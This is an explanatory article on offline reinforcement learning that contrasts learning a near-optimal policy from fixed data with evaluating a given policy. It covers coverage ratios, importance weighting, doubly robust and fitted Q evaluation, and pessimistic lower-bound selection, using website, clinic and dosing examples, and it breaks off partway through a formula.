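# Learning a policy from fixed data and checking it before use: why the two need different data assumptions

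## What is the difference between learning a policy from a fixed dataset and checking one?

A record of past decisions and their results can be used to find a good policy, meaning a rule for making future decisions, or to estimate how well a given policy would perform. The first task is called offline policy learning (or policy optimization in some papers), and the second is called offline policy evaluation or off-policy evaluation. Both belong to offline reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that works from existing data and runs no new trials. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, describe them as two related tasks on the same historical data. For learning, theorists usually require data about some good policy, whereas for evaluation they require data about the particular policy being evaluated. Part of this difference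 is provably unavoidable, but part may only reflect the methods researchers have found so far.

Suppose a website has made 1,000 decisions, each time choosing one of three actions, A, B or C, and recording a reward between 0 and 1. It chose A 900 times, with an average reward of 0.70, and B 100 times, with an average of 0.60. It never chose C. Suppose also that the visitors who got A were no different, as a group, from those who got B.

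Three questions about this log are easy to confuse: which action the site should use from now on, what that action would earn, and whether it is nearly the best of the three actions.

A's mean reward is the easiest to estimate. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent numbers between 0 and 1, puts the true mean within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the observed mean with probability at least 1 − δ, where n is the number of observations. At 95% confidence, this gives 0.70 ± 0.045 for A and 0.60 ± 0.136 for B. C's mean could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

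The site can still choose an action without being certain about every number, and A is the sensible pick. By the same inequality, applied to the gap between the two averages, B could truly be better than A, but only by about 0.04 per visit. So if the best action is one of the two that the site tried, choosing A falls short of the best by at most that much.

The answer to the third question depends on that "if". A is probably the best action if C would earn 0.50, but it falls short by about 0.30 if C would earn 1.00. The log would look the same in both cases, and ten million more visits with actions chosen the same way would not help. Deciding between the two cases therefore requires an assumption, such as that the best action is among those tried. Much of the theory of offline learning assumes something like this.

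A more modest question is whether A beats what the site does now. The current mix earns the average of the whole log, 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.69. Switching to A alone would add about 0.01, which is too little to establish from 1,000 visits. More data of the same sort would answer this question, though, because the comparison doesn't involve C. *A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems* (2026) treats learning an optimal policy and finding one that provably improves on a baseline as separate problems, and notes that the first can be fundamentally harder with observational data.

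### Why a held-out set does not settle it

Checking a classifier is easier than checking a policy from fixed data, and Jiang and Xie (2025) begin *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* with that contrast. Suppose a program has to say whether a photograph contains a cat. If we count its mistakes on 1,000 labelled photographs set aside for testing, then by Hoeffding's inequality the observed error rate is within 0.043 of the true one at 95% confidence. This bound holds for any classifier chosen before the test, whatever its predictions. It also holds for a hundred such classifiers at once if the margin widens to 0.064. Training, model selection and final testing all rely on this guarantee.

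A photograph of a cat is labelled "cat" whatever a program predicts, so the same labelled photographs can be used to score any program.

In a log of decisions, each reward depends on both the visitor and the action. The site knows how a visitor responded to A but will never know how the same visitor would have responded to C. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) call such data "partial-label" in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* and consider this the key difference from evaluation in supervised learning. Dudík and colleagues point out the same problem in medicine, where a clinic learns the outcome of the treatment a patient received but not the outcomes of the alternatives.

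Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, separate two defects in such logs. The logs are biased, because the actions that the old system favoured are over-represented, and incomplete, because feedback on the other actions is missing. An analyst can correct the 9-to-1 imbalance between A and B by giving each logged reward a suitable weight (importance weighting), but cannot estimate C's reward this way because the log contains no observations of C. A model could predict C's reward from an assumed resemblance to A and B, but the prediction would only be as good as that assumption, which the analyst could not test using the log.

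### Why not simply try the policy?

The obvious remedy is to show C to a few hundred visitors. Websites often do this, and Swaminathan and Joachims say companies usually compare a small set of candidate systems in live A/B tests because logs give only partial feedback. But live tests take engineering effort, risk worsening users' experience, and are hard to repeat when online metrics drift from week to week, as Li and colleagues at Yahoo point out.

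Experiments cost far more where people's health is at stake. *Inclusion of phase III clinical trial costs in health economic evaluations* reports published median estimates from $19 million to $200 million for a single phase III trial, the large trial that normally precedes approval of a drug. Those figures leave out capital costs and failures. A computer simulation can't easily replace the trial because, as Jiang and Xie note, accurate simulators of human psychology and biology are hard to build. A learning program that experiments on real patients would make its worst decisions at the start, when it has the least data. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025) write in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* that experiments in the real environment are often unsafe, illegal or costly.

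So people use existing records. In *Reporting of Observational Studies Explicitly Aiming to Emulate Randomized Trials*, Hansford, Cashin and colleagues (2023) found 200 studies, published over about ten years, that used existing data to imitate a specified trial of a medical intervention. Of these, 168 had been published since January 2020.

### States, policies and values

Most decisions depend on circumstances and come in sequences, so describing them takes more terms than the website example did. A state describes the situation when a decision is made, such as a patient's condition. In each state the decision-maker takes an action and receives a reward. The situation then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. Mathematicians call this a Markov decision process. The horizon, H, is the number of decisions in one run. The website example has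 a single state and H = 1.

A policy π gives, for each state s, the probability π(a | s) of taking each action a. "Always A" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin between A and B". The behaviour policy, μ, is the policy that made the decisions in the data. On the website it picked A about nine times in ten; an analyst may or may not know such probabilities exactly. The value of a policy is the total reward it would earn on average over a run:

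J(π) = E_π[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H]

Here r₁ is the reward for the first decision, r₂ the reward for the second, and so on, and E_π means the average over runs in which π makes every choice. Some papers let the run continue forever and shrink each successive reward by a further constant factor, which keeps the total finite and changes little in what follows.

When H is greater than 1, a policy affects which states occur as well as what happens in them. Suppose a clinic sees each patient twice, and everyone arrives with a mild illness. After treatment A, 10% are severely ill at the second visit; after treatment B, 50% are. If the doctors in the records always began with A, 1,000 patients would yield about 100 severe second visits, whereas a plan that begins with B would produce 500. The records therefore contain few of the severe cases that the plan would have to handle, regardless of what they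 show about B itself.

Occupancy expresses this in numbers. Write d^π(s, a) for the share of all steps, averaged over runs, at which policy π is in state s and takes action a. If r(s, a) is the average reward for that pair, then

J(π) = H × Σ d^π(s, a) r(s, a),

with the sum running over all pairs of state and action. Two policies in the same environment can therefore differ in value only by visiting the pairs at different rates. (Many papers keep a separate occupancy for each step, or discount later visits; the idea is the same.)

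Datasets also differ in whether they keep each run whole. Trajectory data record the states, actions and rewards of a run in order. Other datasets, and most theorems, use single steps, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Splitting trajectories into single steps discards the record of which steps belong to the same run, such as one patient's successive visits, so one can no longer calculate the total reward of a run.

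### The two goals as formulas

Let π⋆ be the best policy, either of all policies or of some set under consideration. Offline learning takes the data and returns a policy π̂ such that

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ ε.

The left-hand side is the regret. Offline evaluation takes the data together with a target policy π, the one whose value is in question, and returns a number Ĵ(π) such that

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ ε.

Because the data are random, each guarantee holds only with a high probability of at least 1 − δ. Yin and colleagues set out the two goals this way, and *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) proves a separate theorem for each.

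The formulas look alike but state different requirements. Regret is a difference between two values, so adding 0.2 to the reward of every action on the website raises the value of A by 0.2 but leaves the regret of choosing A unchanged. A guarantee of small regret therefore doesn't determine J(π̂), even approximately, unless J(π⋆) is also known. An accurate estimate of one policy's value, in turn, doesn't show whether another policy is better, as with A and C.

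A learning method can also select a policy that keeps to actions the data cover well, whereas an evaluation method has to assess a fixed policy it is given, including what that policy does in situations that rarely appear in the data.

Accurate evaluation can still produce good learning, if there is enough of it. Suppose an analyst could estimate the value of every candidate policy to within ε/2, and then chose the policy π̂ with the highest estimate. The best policy's true value is at most ε/2 above its estimate, its estimate is no higher than that of π̂, and the estimate for π̂ is at most ε/2 above the truth. Altogether

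J(π⋆) ≤ Ĵ(π⋆) + ε/2 ≤ Ĵ(π̂) + ε/2 ≤ J(π̂) + ε,

so the regret is at most ε. This is roughly the reasoning behind the expectation, in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011), that better evaluation generally leads to better optimization. The argument is sound but it demands accuracy for every candidate, bad ones included, and learning may not need that much. Methods that choose by a lower confidence bound on the value, an approach known as pessimism, are the main way to get by with less.

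In practice, the two tasks often follow one another. Yin and colleagues give the example of traders who learn a strategy from past data and then backtest it before risking money on it. They also mention doctors who must judge a treatment plan that came from experience rather than from learning on data, which is a pure evaluation problem. Being able to learn a good policy does not guarantee being able to check it. *NFQ2.0* (2025) is a study of CartPole, the standard exercise of balancing a pole on a moving cart. Learning from stored data worked when the data contained enough good runs, but the experimenters could not tell from stored data which of the learned policies was best or when to stop training, which the paper calls "the real problem".

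### Coverage

What separates the answerable questions about the website from the unanswerable ones is coverage, the extent to which the data contain what a policy would do. The usual measure compares the policy's occupancy with d^D(s, a), the share of the data that each pair makes up, and takes the worst case:

coverage ratio of π = the largest value of d^π(s, a) / d^D(s, a) over all pairs.

This ratio is called concentrability. A value near 1 means the data closely resemble what the policy would produce. A large value means the policy relies on something rare in the data, and an infinite value means it relies on something absent from them. With a single state, "Always A" chooses A with probability 1 and A makes up 0.9 of the log, so the ratio is 1/0.9.

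| Policy | Value suggested by the log | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.70 | 1.1 |
| A or B, equally often | 0.65 | 5 |
| Always B | 0.60 | 10 |
| A, B or C, equally often | between 0.43 and 0.77 | infinite |
| Always C | between 0 and 1 | infinite |

The middle column treats the observed averages as exact, but the fourth row still shows that an infinite ratio doesn't have to mean we know nothing about a policy. The data cover two thirds of that policy's behaviour, and the uncertainty comes from the remaining third.

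Theorems differ in which policies the data must cover. All-policy coverage requires a bounded ratio for every policy under consideration, and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) notes that algorithms typically need it when they have no built-in protection against overestimation. Single-policy coverage requires a bounded ratio for only one named policy, usually an optimal one. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, consider full coverage often unrealistic, because the learner did not control how the data were collected, and perhaps unnecessary when the aim is a single near-optimal policy. The website's log fails the all-policy condition because of C. It meets the single-policy condition if A or B is the best action and fails it if C is, but the analyst cannot tell from the log which is the case.

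Evaluating a given policy also requires the data to cover one policy, but that policy is the target, which may not be a good one. *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (2010) showed that an analyst can evaluate a policy whose actions have adequate support in the log, and can learn a policy that competes with the best of the adequately supported ones. A log of good decisions therefore helps more with learning a good policy than with evaluating one that takes different actions. In *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) study which actions a firm should log if it wants to evaluate policies later. They find that concentrating on high-reward actions reduces the variance of the estimate but risks missing actions that the target policy will take. For example, a site that shows A nine times in ten collects excellent evidence about A but little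 evidence for evaluating a proposal to show B.

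## What must the data contain to estimate the value of one given policy?

Suppose the website chose A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and a manager proposes choosing between them with a fair coin. The coin toss would select B five times as often as the site did, so an analyst can count each logged reward for B five times (0.5/0.1) and each reward for A about 0.56 times (0.5/0.9). The reweighted rewards add up to 350 for A and 300 for B. Dividing their sum by the 1,000 visits gives 0.65, which would be the average reward per visit under the coin toss if the observed averages for A and B were exact.

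This method is importance weighting. The weight of a logged decision is w = π(a | s)/μ(a | s), where π is the target policy and μ the behaviour policy, and the estimate is the average of w × reward. It is unbiased, meaning right on average over repeated datasets, because μ cancels. In any state s, the expected weighted reward is

Σ μ(a | s) × [π(a | s)/μ(a | s)] × r(s, a) = Σ π(a | s) r(s, a),

and the right-hand side is what π would earn there.

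The cancellation works only if μ(a | s) is above zero for every action π might take. An action with zero probability under μ drops out of the sum. For a policy that chose A, B and C equally often, the weighted average would settle at 0.43, as if C earned nothing. The analyst also needs to know the probabilities μ(a | s). A website that randomises by computer can record them, but a hospital usually has to estimate how likely its doctors were to choose each treatment.

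### Weighting whole runs

The same idea works for a sequence of decisions. The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its starting state, multiplied by the probability of each action and each change of state along the way. Only the action probabilities depend on the policy, so everything else cancels when we divide the trajectory's probability under π by its probability under μ:

W = [π(a₁ | s₁)/μ(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [π(a_H | s_H)/μ(a_H | s_H)].

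The average of W × total reward is then an unbiased estimate of J(π), and the analyst needs no model of the environment.

The product is also the method's great weakness. Jiang and Xie illustrate this with a very simple sequential problem that has one state, two actions, and a behaviour policy that chooses each action with probability 1/2 at every step. If the target policy always chooses the first action, then over 20 steps only one trajectory in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 matches it. That trajectory has a weight of 1,048,576, and all the others have a weight of zero.

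With 10,000 recorded runs, the chance that even one matches is about 1%, so the estimate is nearly always zero. If one run does match, the estimate is about 105 times that run's total reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, the estimate could reach 2,100, even though the true value can't exceed 20. The estimator is still unbiased, so unbiasedness alone doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate.

Yet the same data contain 200,000 decisions, and the first action was taken in about 100,000 of them. Averaging the rewards from those 100,000 decisions and multiplying by 20 gives the policy's value to within about 0.09 at 95% confidence. The target policy always takes the first action, which appears in half the data, so the coverage ratio over states and actions is only 2.

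The general bound has the same shape. If no single-step ratio π/μ exceeds C_A, then W can be as large as C_A to the power H, and Jiang and Xie bound the error of importance weighting by a constant times

V × √(C_A^H × ln(1/δ)/n),

where V is the largest possible total reward and n the number of runs. The exponential factor is harmless only when the two policies are very similar. For example, a ratio of at most 1.05 over 20 steps keeps the weight below 2.7.

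A stepwise version weights each reward only by the actions taken up to that point, since later actions can't affect it. This helps with early rewards, but in the example, it is more likely than not that none of the 10,000 runs still matches from the fourteenth step on. Yin and colleagues add that the exponential dependence on the horizon, often called the curse of horizon, is unavoidable in large state spaces without further assumptions.

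### How much data is left after weighting

Analysts often summarise the damage from uneven weights by an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted observations that would give roughly the same precision:

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

For the website's 1,000 visits, n_eff is 900 for "Always A", 360 for the fair coin and 100 for "Always B". Since the weights average 1 when coverage holds, n_eff is about n divided by the average squared weight. In the 20-step example, 10,000 runs give an n_eff of about 0.01.

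The effective sample size is calculated only from actions in the log, so it can't show that an action is missing altogether. A policy that chooses A, B and C equally often has an effective sample size of 360, the same as the fair coin, even though C never appears in the log. The average weight does show the gap. It is 1 for the coin but only 0.67 for the three-way policy, which chooses C a third of the time.

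Weighted importance sampling divides the sum of weighted rewards by the sum of the weights instead of by n. This keeps the estimate within the range of the observed rewards but adds a small bias that shrinks as the data grow. In the 20-step example, a single matching run would give an estimate equal to that run's total reward, rather than 105 times as much, but the estimate would still rest on one run. When actions are missing from the data, normalising can hide the problem. For the three-way policy it gives 0.65, which assumes that C earns the average of what A and B earn.

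Doubly robust estimation reduces the weights' influence by adding a model of the rewards. Let q(s, a) be the model's prediction and q(s, π) its average over the actions π would take. For one decision, the estimate is the average of

q(s, π) + w × (r − q(s, a)).

The estimator starts with the model's prediction and corrects it using the weighted prediction errors. Suppose the model wrongly predicts a reward of 0.50 for B. The 100 logged rewards for B are 0.10 higher on average. With a weight of 10 each, these errors add 0.10 when averaged over all 1,000 visits, which brings the estimate for "Always B" back to 0.60. If instead the model is right and the weights are wrong, the prediction errors average zero for each action, so the wrong weights do not bias the estimate. The estimator is called doubly robust because only one of the two, the model or the weights, has to be correct.

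A good model also reduces the variance, because the weights then multiply prediction errors instead of whole rewards. The reduction depends on how predictable the rewards are. Yin and colleagues note that for single decisions with very many states and no assumptions about average rewards, plain importance weighting is already optimal in the worst case. Over long sequences, the error of doubly robust estimators built on whole-run weights can still grow exponentially with H.

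### Fitted Q evaluation

The 20-step problem seems easy because every decision happens in the same state, so one run's fifth decision is as informative as another's nineteenth. Whole-run weights don't use this fact, but fitted Q evaluation does by estimating Q_h(s, a), the expected total reward from step h onwards after taking action a in state s and then following π.

In the two-visit clinic, 10% of patients are severely ill at the second visit after treatment A and 50% after B. Suppose the records now cover 1,000 patients, half started on A and half on B, and the doctors always repeated their first choice at the second visit. The reward is 1 if the patient ends up well and 0 otherwise. We want to evaluate a plan that starts with B and switches to A at the second visit.

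No patient in the records followed that plan, so every whole-run weight is zero. Fitted Q evaluation proceeds backwards:

1. It begins with the last decision. Among the patients given A at the second visit, suppose that 90% of the 450 mild cases and 40% of the 50 severe cases ended up well. The estimates are f₂(mild, A) = 0.90 and f₂(severe, A) = 0.40.
2. It then labels each patient who began with B by the estimated result of giving A at the second visit. Half of them were mild by then and get 0.90, and half were severe and get 0.40, so f₁(mild, B) = 0.65.
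3. Every patient starts mild and the plan starts with B, so the plan's estimated value is 0.65.

With more states, regression replaces the averages. Working backwards from the last step, the analyst fits a function f_h at each step h to predict r + f_{h+1}(s′, π) from the state and action, where s′ is the next state. After the last step, f is zero. The data can consist of separate single steps, and the method doesn't use the behaviour policy's probabilities.

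This is possible because we assume that the state captures everything relevant. For the clinic's estimate of 0.65, we assume that a severely ill patient who started on B responds to A as well as one who started on A. If B leaves patients weaker in ways the records omit, the estimate is wrong, and we can't detect the error from the records because they contain no patient who switched from B to A.

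### From one-step errors to an error in value

An error in one of these regressions affects the final estimate in proportion to how often the target policy leads to the situation that regression covers. If the estimated success rate for severe cases is 0.40 but the true rate is 0.30, the estimate of the plan's value is off by 0.05, because only half of its patients reach that state.

To state this in general, define the one-step error of the fitted functions as

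e_h(s, a) = f_h(s, a) − r(s, a) − E[f_{h+1}(s′, π)].

Now average e_h over runs of π. The next action in such a run comes from π, so the last term is just the average of f_{h+1} at the next step of the run. When we add up the errors for all H steps, each f_{h+1} appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, and cancels. Only f₁ and the rewards remain:

Ĵ(π) − J(π) = E_π[e₁ + e₂ + … + e_H],

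where Ĵ(π) is the average of f₁ at the start. Jiang and Xie call the discounted version of this identity Bellman error telescoping. It is exact for any functions f, however bad.

The regressions control the errors on the data, whereas the identity needs them averaged over π's own visits. The coverage ratio C connects the two. Count the step number as part of the state, and let ε be the root mean square of e over the data. Then

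|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| = H × |average of e over d^π|
≤ H × √(average of e² over d^π)
≤ H × √(C × average of e² over the data) = H × √C × ε.

The first inequality holds because the size of an average never exceeds the root mean square. The second holds because π visits no pair more than C times as often as that pair appears in the data. In the clinic, the plan gives A to a severe patient in half of its runs, and this happens in 5% of the recorded runs, so C = 10.

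With n records, ε shrinks like 1/√n, provided the function class satisfies Bellman completeness, which means that applying the recursion to any function in the class gives another function in the class. A target policy with ten times the coverage ratio therefore needs ten times as much data for the same guarantee. In the 20-step problem, coverage multiplies the error bound by √2, or about 1.4, whereas the factor for whole-run weighting is √1,048,576 = 1,024.

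Some dependence on coverage is unavoidable. For problems with finitely many states and actions, Yin and colleagues present a lower bound on the variance of any unbiased estimator. Each state-action pair adds to this bound its share of the data, multiplied by the square of its coverage ratio and by the variance of what follows (the reward plus the value of the next state). Rare pairs can therefore add a lot to the bound, unless what follows them is predictable. Fitted Q evaluation attains the bound in large samples. Averaging the total rewards is therefore not the most precise method, even when the data come from the target policy itself.

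### What linear features change

The coverage ratio treats each state-action pair as unrelated to the others. If rewards follow a known pattern, much less coverage is enough.

Suppose the only decision is a drug's dose, and the average benefit changes linearly with the dose. In the records, half of the patients received dose 1 and half received dose 3. Nobody received dose 2, so its coverage ratio is infinite. An analyst who assumes linearity can still estimate the average benefit of dose 2 by averaging the mean benefits at doses 1 and 3.

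Describe each decision by a feature vector φ, here (1, dose), and let Σ be the average of φφᵀ over the data. If φ̄ is the average feature vector under the target policy, then the relevant measure of coverage is

φ̄ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ̄.

It equals 1 for dose 2, the same as for data collected by the target policy. It is 2 for dose 1 and 5 for dose 4, which requires extrapolation. It is also 1 for a policy that chooses between doses 0 and 4 by coin toss. Both doses are outside the recorded range, but their average is 2, and only the average affects the policy's value. These results all assume a straight line, which records of only two doses can't test.

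For sequences of decisions, Jiang and Xie give the same formula, with φ̄ averaged over all the target policy's steps. It again requires Bellman completeness. Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, drop that requirement and assume only that the target policy's own value function is linear. They study LSTDQ, which solves a set of linear equations for the coefficients directly instead of through a chain of regressions. LSTDQ needs data that cover the features that would arise in a simplified linear system, fitted to the way features change from one step to the next. These can differ from the features the policy would actually meet. With Bellman completeness, the two notions of coverage agree.

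*Q-MMR* (2026) extends these findings beyond linear functions, using weights learned from the data. The average squared weight measures coverage and also determines the effective sample size. An analyst can calculate it from the dataset.

### Learning the ratio itself

Instead of estimating future rewards, an analyst can estimate how often the target policy would visit each pair compared with the data, w(s, a) = d^π(s, a)/d^D(s, a). The value is then

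J(π) = H × average over the data of w(s, a) × r.

In the 20-step problem, these weights are 2 for the first action and 0 for the second. Each weight corrects the frequency of a pair once, whereas a whole-run weight multiplies together the corrections for every step.

The difficulty is that nobody has observed d^π. However, the visits must add up, since a policy can only be in a state if it started there or arrived from somewhere else. For any test function f that is zero after the last step, the same cancellation as before gives

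H × average over the data of w(s, a) × [f(s, a) − f(s′, π)] = average of f(s₁, π) at the start.

Many methods look for the w that comes closest to satisfying this equation for a class of test functions. They must also assume that the class is rich enough to expose any wrong w. *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) avoids this assumption with an iterative method for discounted rewards. The method starts from any guess at the ratio, moves the reweighted data one step forward under π, mixes in the starting distribution, fits a new ratio to the result, and repeats. Each exact update multiplies the distance to the true ratio, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, by at most the discount factor. Fitting by the same measure preserves this progress, so the class used to fit the ratio mainly needs to contain the true ratio, at least approximately.

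Yin and colleagues compare the main estimators for problems with few states. In the table, K is the largest ratio of state frequencies multiplied by the largest ratio of action probabilities, and n is the number of runs.

| Method | Uses logging probabilities | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-run importance weighting | yes | exponential in H, over n |
| Doubly robust, whole-run weights | yes | exponential in H, over n |
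| Estimated state ratios, weights for current action | yes | H³K/n |
| Fitted Q evaluation | no | H²K/n |

The last two methods have an additional bias if their model of the problem is wrong, for example because the recorded state leaves out something relevant.

Learned ratios also give a better doubly robust estimator for sequences:

average of f(s₁, π) at the start + H × average over the data of w(s, a) × [r + f(s′, π) − f(s, a)].

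By the telescoping identity, the first term is off by H times the average of e over π's visits. The second term subtracts H times the average of w × e over the data. The two cancel if w is the true ratio, and both are zero if f is the true value function, because e is then zero. When w and f are both slightly wrong, the remaining error is H times the average of (true ratio − w) × e over the data, which is a product of two errors. The error in the estimated value can therefore shrink like 1/√n even if the errors in w and f shrink only like n^(−1/4).

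### When the ratio has no upper limit

All these guarantees assume that the largest ratio is finite, which is a strong assumption when the state has no upper limit. Mehrabi and Wager (2024) give the example of a queue in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap*. If the target policy attracts more customers than the behaviour policy did, long queues become more common, and the ratio grows without bound as the queue gets longer, even though every queue length may occasionally appear in the data.

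Their weaker condition limits how often large ratios occur in the data. For some δ > 0, the probability that the ratio exceeds y must be at most a constant divided by y^(1+δ). (This δ is unrelated to confidence levels.) They then cap the weights in the doubly robust estimator at a level that rises with the amount of data. This introduces some bias but prevents a few extreme states from dominating the estimate.

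If δ is above 1, the average squared ratio is finite, and the error shrinks like 1/√T, where T is the length of the recorded run. A bounded ratio would give the same rate. If δ is below 1, the error shrinks like T^(−δ/(1+δ)), assuming the estimated ratio and value function are accurate enough. At δ = 0.4, halving the error takes about 11 times as much data, compared with 4 times at the 1/√T rate.

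The value of δ depends partly on how quickly the influence of earlier states fades. If the action ratio π/μ is at most 2 and every step shrinks the difference between any two state distributions by more than half, Mehrabi and Wager's result gives δ > 1. When that influence lasts longer, δ is smaller because the target policy's unusual choices have more time to accumulate. Hu and Wager had already proved that no estimator can converge faster on some problems of this kind, so the slower rate is not just a limitation of the capped estimator.

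In a simulated queue, the behaviour policy chose the busier of two arrival rates 10% of the time, and the target policy always chose it. Capping reduced the mean squared error at every run length from 10,000 to 40,000 steps. Mehrabi and Wager gave both the capped and the uncapped estimator the exact ratio, so the comparison isolates the effect of capping. In practice, an analyst would also have to estimate the ratio, which is hard in the states where it is large. The condition still requires the action ratio π/μ to be bounded, so the target policy can't use actions that the data lack.

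### Only the target policy needs coverage

Every average in these results is over either the data or the target policy's own visits, so the results don't depend on what other policies would do or how much reward they would earn.

Suppose a third treatment, which the clinic has never used, would cure everyone. The clinic's records then cannot be used to find the best plan, but the estimate of 0.65 for starting with B and switching to A is as good as before.

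Having only one policy to evaluate also helps. Amortila and colleagues point out that when the target policy is fixed in advance, the error bound for a single decision with linear rewards doesn't grow with the number of features, because the coefficients need to be accurate only in the direction of that policy's average features. The usual bounds cover all directions at once and do grow with the number of features. But Yin and colleagues say that evaluating every possible policy at the same time requires data on every state and action that any policy could reach, and they regard such evaluation as generally harder than learning a good policy.

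## What must the data contain to find a near-optimal policy?

The most direct way to learn a policy is to estimate every candidate's value and choose the one with the highest estimate, which works if all the estimates are accurate. But the error of each estimate grows with the square root of that policy's coverage ratio, C_π, so the guarantee is only as good as the coverage of the worst-covered candidate. Jiang and Xie prove such a guarantee for discounted rewards. For runs of H steps it becomes

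J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ constant × H × V × √(max C_π × ln(|F| × |Π|/δ)/n),

where the maximum is over all candidate policies, V is the largest possible total reward, |F| and |Π| are the numbers of candidate value functions and policies, and n is the number of recorded steps.

The number of policies matters little, since going from a thousand candidates to a million adds only about 7 to the logarithm. Coverage matters much more, because the largest ratio multiplies the amount of data required. A single candidate that relies on something absent from the data makes the bound infinite, even if nobody would want to use that candidate.

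### How a rarely tried action can win

A bad policy affects the guarantee because its estimated value may be far too high. Suppose the website had also shown C to five visitors, every reward is 0 or 1, and C's true mean is 0.50. The chance that at least four visitors give a reward of 1 is 6/32, or about 19%. C's average would then be at least 0.80, and the site would switch from A to C. If A's true mean is 0.70, this mistake lowers the expected reward by 0.20 per visit. Another million visits to A would not make the mistake less likely. With twenty actions like C, each tried five times, there is a 98% chance that at least one would look better than A.

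Chen and colleagues give a similar example in which one action earns 1 on average and the other earns 0, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. The data contain the worse action once and the better action every other time. Choosing the action with the higher observed average loses at least 0.075 in expectation, however large the dataset. In large datasets the loss is about 0.16, the probability that the single observation of the worse action exceeds 1. The best action's coverage ratio is almost exactly 1, so even nearly perfect coverage of the best policy does not ensure that this method's expected loss shrinks to zero as the dataset grows.

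Methods that avoid listing every policy have the same weakness. Fitted Q iteration works backwards like fitted Q evaluation, but at each later step it assumes the action with the highest estimate instead of the target policy's action. If e_h is again the one-step error of the fitted function, Jiang and Xie's bound amounts to

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ E_π̂[e₁ + … + e_H] − E_π⋆[e₁ + … + e_H].

The regret is therefore small if the data cover both the best policy and the learned one. Covering the best policy is a natural requirement, but the learned policy is not known in advance, so the theorem assumes that the data cover every policy the method might return.

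### When no dataset covers every policy

All-policy coverage can be impractical to achieve. Jiang and Xie consider a decision tree in which every sequence of actions leads to a different state, so each path through the tree is a policy. With two actions and 20 steps, the last step has 1,048,576 combinations of state and action. Their shares of the last-step data add up to 1, so at least one combination has a share of no more than 1/1,048,576. The policy whose path ends at that combination always reaches it, so its coverage ratio at that step is at least 1,048,576, however the analyst collects the data.

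The same tree doesn't cause this problem for a single good policy. If half of the recorded runs follow the best path, the best policy's coverage ratio is at most 2.

Some environments make all-policy coverage easier. In the 20-step problem with only one state, random actions cover every policy with a ratio of 2. Jiang and Xie describe problems in which d hidden factors determine how states change. For any such problem, some data distribution keeps every policy's ratio below d times the number of actions, even if there are very many states, but existing records may not follow that distribution.

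### Choosing by the lower bound

A pessimistic learner doesn't need data that cover bad policies, because it chooses the action with the highest lower confidence bound rather than the highest average. For the website, Hoeffding's inequality gives the following intervals, which hold for all three actions at once with 95% confidence.

| Action | Visits | Average | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
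| A | 900 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| B | 100 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| C | 5 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 1.00 |

C has the highest average, but A has the highest lower bound, so a pessimistic learner chooses A.

The proof that this works takes two lines. Let R(a) be the true mean reward of action a and L(a) its lower bound, and suppose that L(a) ≤ R(a) for every action. If a⋆ is the best action and â the one with the highest lower bound, then

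R(a⋆) − R(â) ≤ R(a⋆) − L(â)
≤ R(a⋆) − L(a⋆).

The first line holds because L(â) ≤ R(â), and the second because no action has a higher lower bound than â. The result depends only on how far the best action's lower bound is below its true mean. If L(a) is the observed average minus a margin b(a), this distance is at most 2b(a⋆). The other actions can have margins of any size, because a large margin only makes an action less likely to be chosen.

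If B is the best action, the bound on the site's regret is 2 × 0.155 = 0.31. The table gives a tighter limit of 0.10, since B's mean is at most 0.75 and A's is at least 0.65. If C is the best, the general bound exceeds 1 and is useless, but the table limits the regret to 0.35. Pessimism protects the site from choosing C because of lucky data, but it can't show that C is good.

Chen and colleagues turn the argument into a rate, which they credit to Rashidinejad and colleagues (2021). Let C⋆ be the best policy's coverage ratio. The best action then makes up about N/C⋆ of N records, so its margin is about √(C⋆/N). For k actions and noise of standard deviation 1, the regret is at most

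4 × √(C⋆ × ln(4k/δ)/N),

once N is at least 8C⋆ ln(2/δ). Reaching a regret of ε therefore takes about C⋆/ε² records, and the learner doesn't need to know C⋆.

A learner could also be cautious by minimising the largest regret that the intervals allow. Suppose one action certainly earns 0.50 and another earns between 0.40 and 1.00. The first has the higher lower bound, but choosing it could lead to a regret of 0.50, compared with at most 0.10 for the second. Jiang and Xie point out that the two rules can disagree and that randomising between actions can reduce the largest regret further. For the website, both rules rank A above C, because choosing C could lead to a regret of about 0.65.

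### Penalties at each state and action

The two-line proof also works for sequences of decisions, with L(π) as a lower bound on J(π). The hard part is calculating L(π), because an obvious choice, the estimated value minus its error bound, depends on the coverage ratio. The website's ratio follows directly from the log, but a clinic's depends on how often a plan would lead to each state, which the analyst has to estimate from the same limited records.

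Jin, Yang and Wang (2021) and Rashidinejad and colleagues instead apply a penalty to each pair of state and action, as Chen and colleagues explain. Working backwards from the last step, the learner calculates

Q_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + average estimated value of the next state − b_h(s, a),

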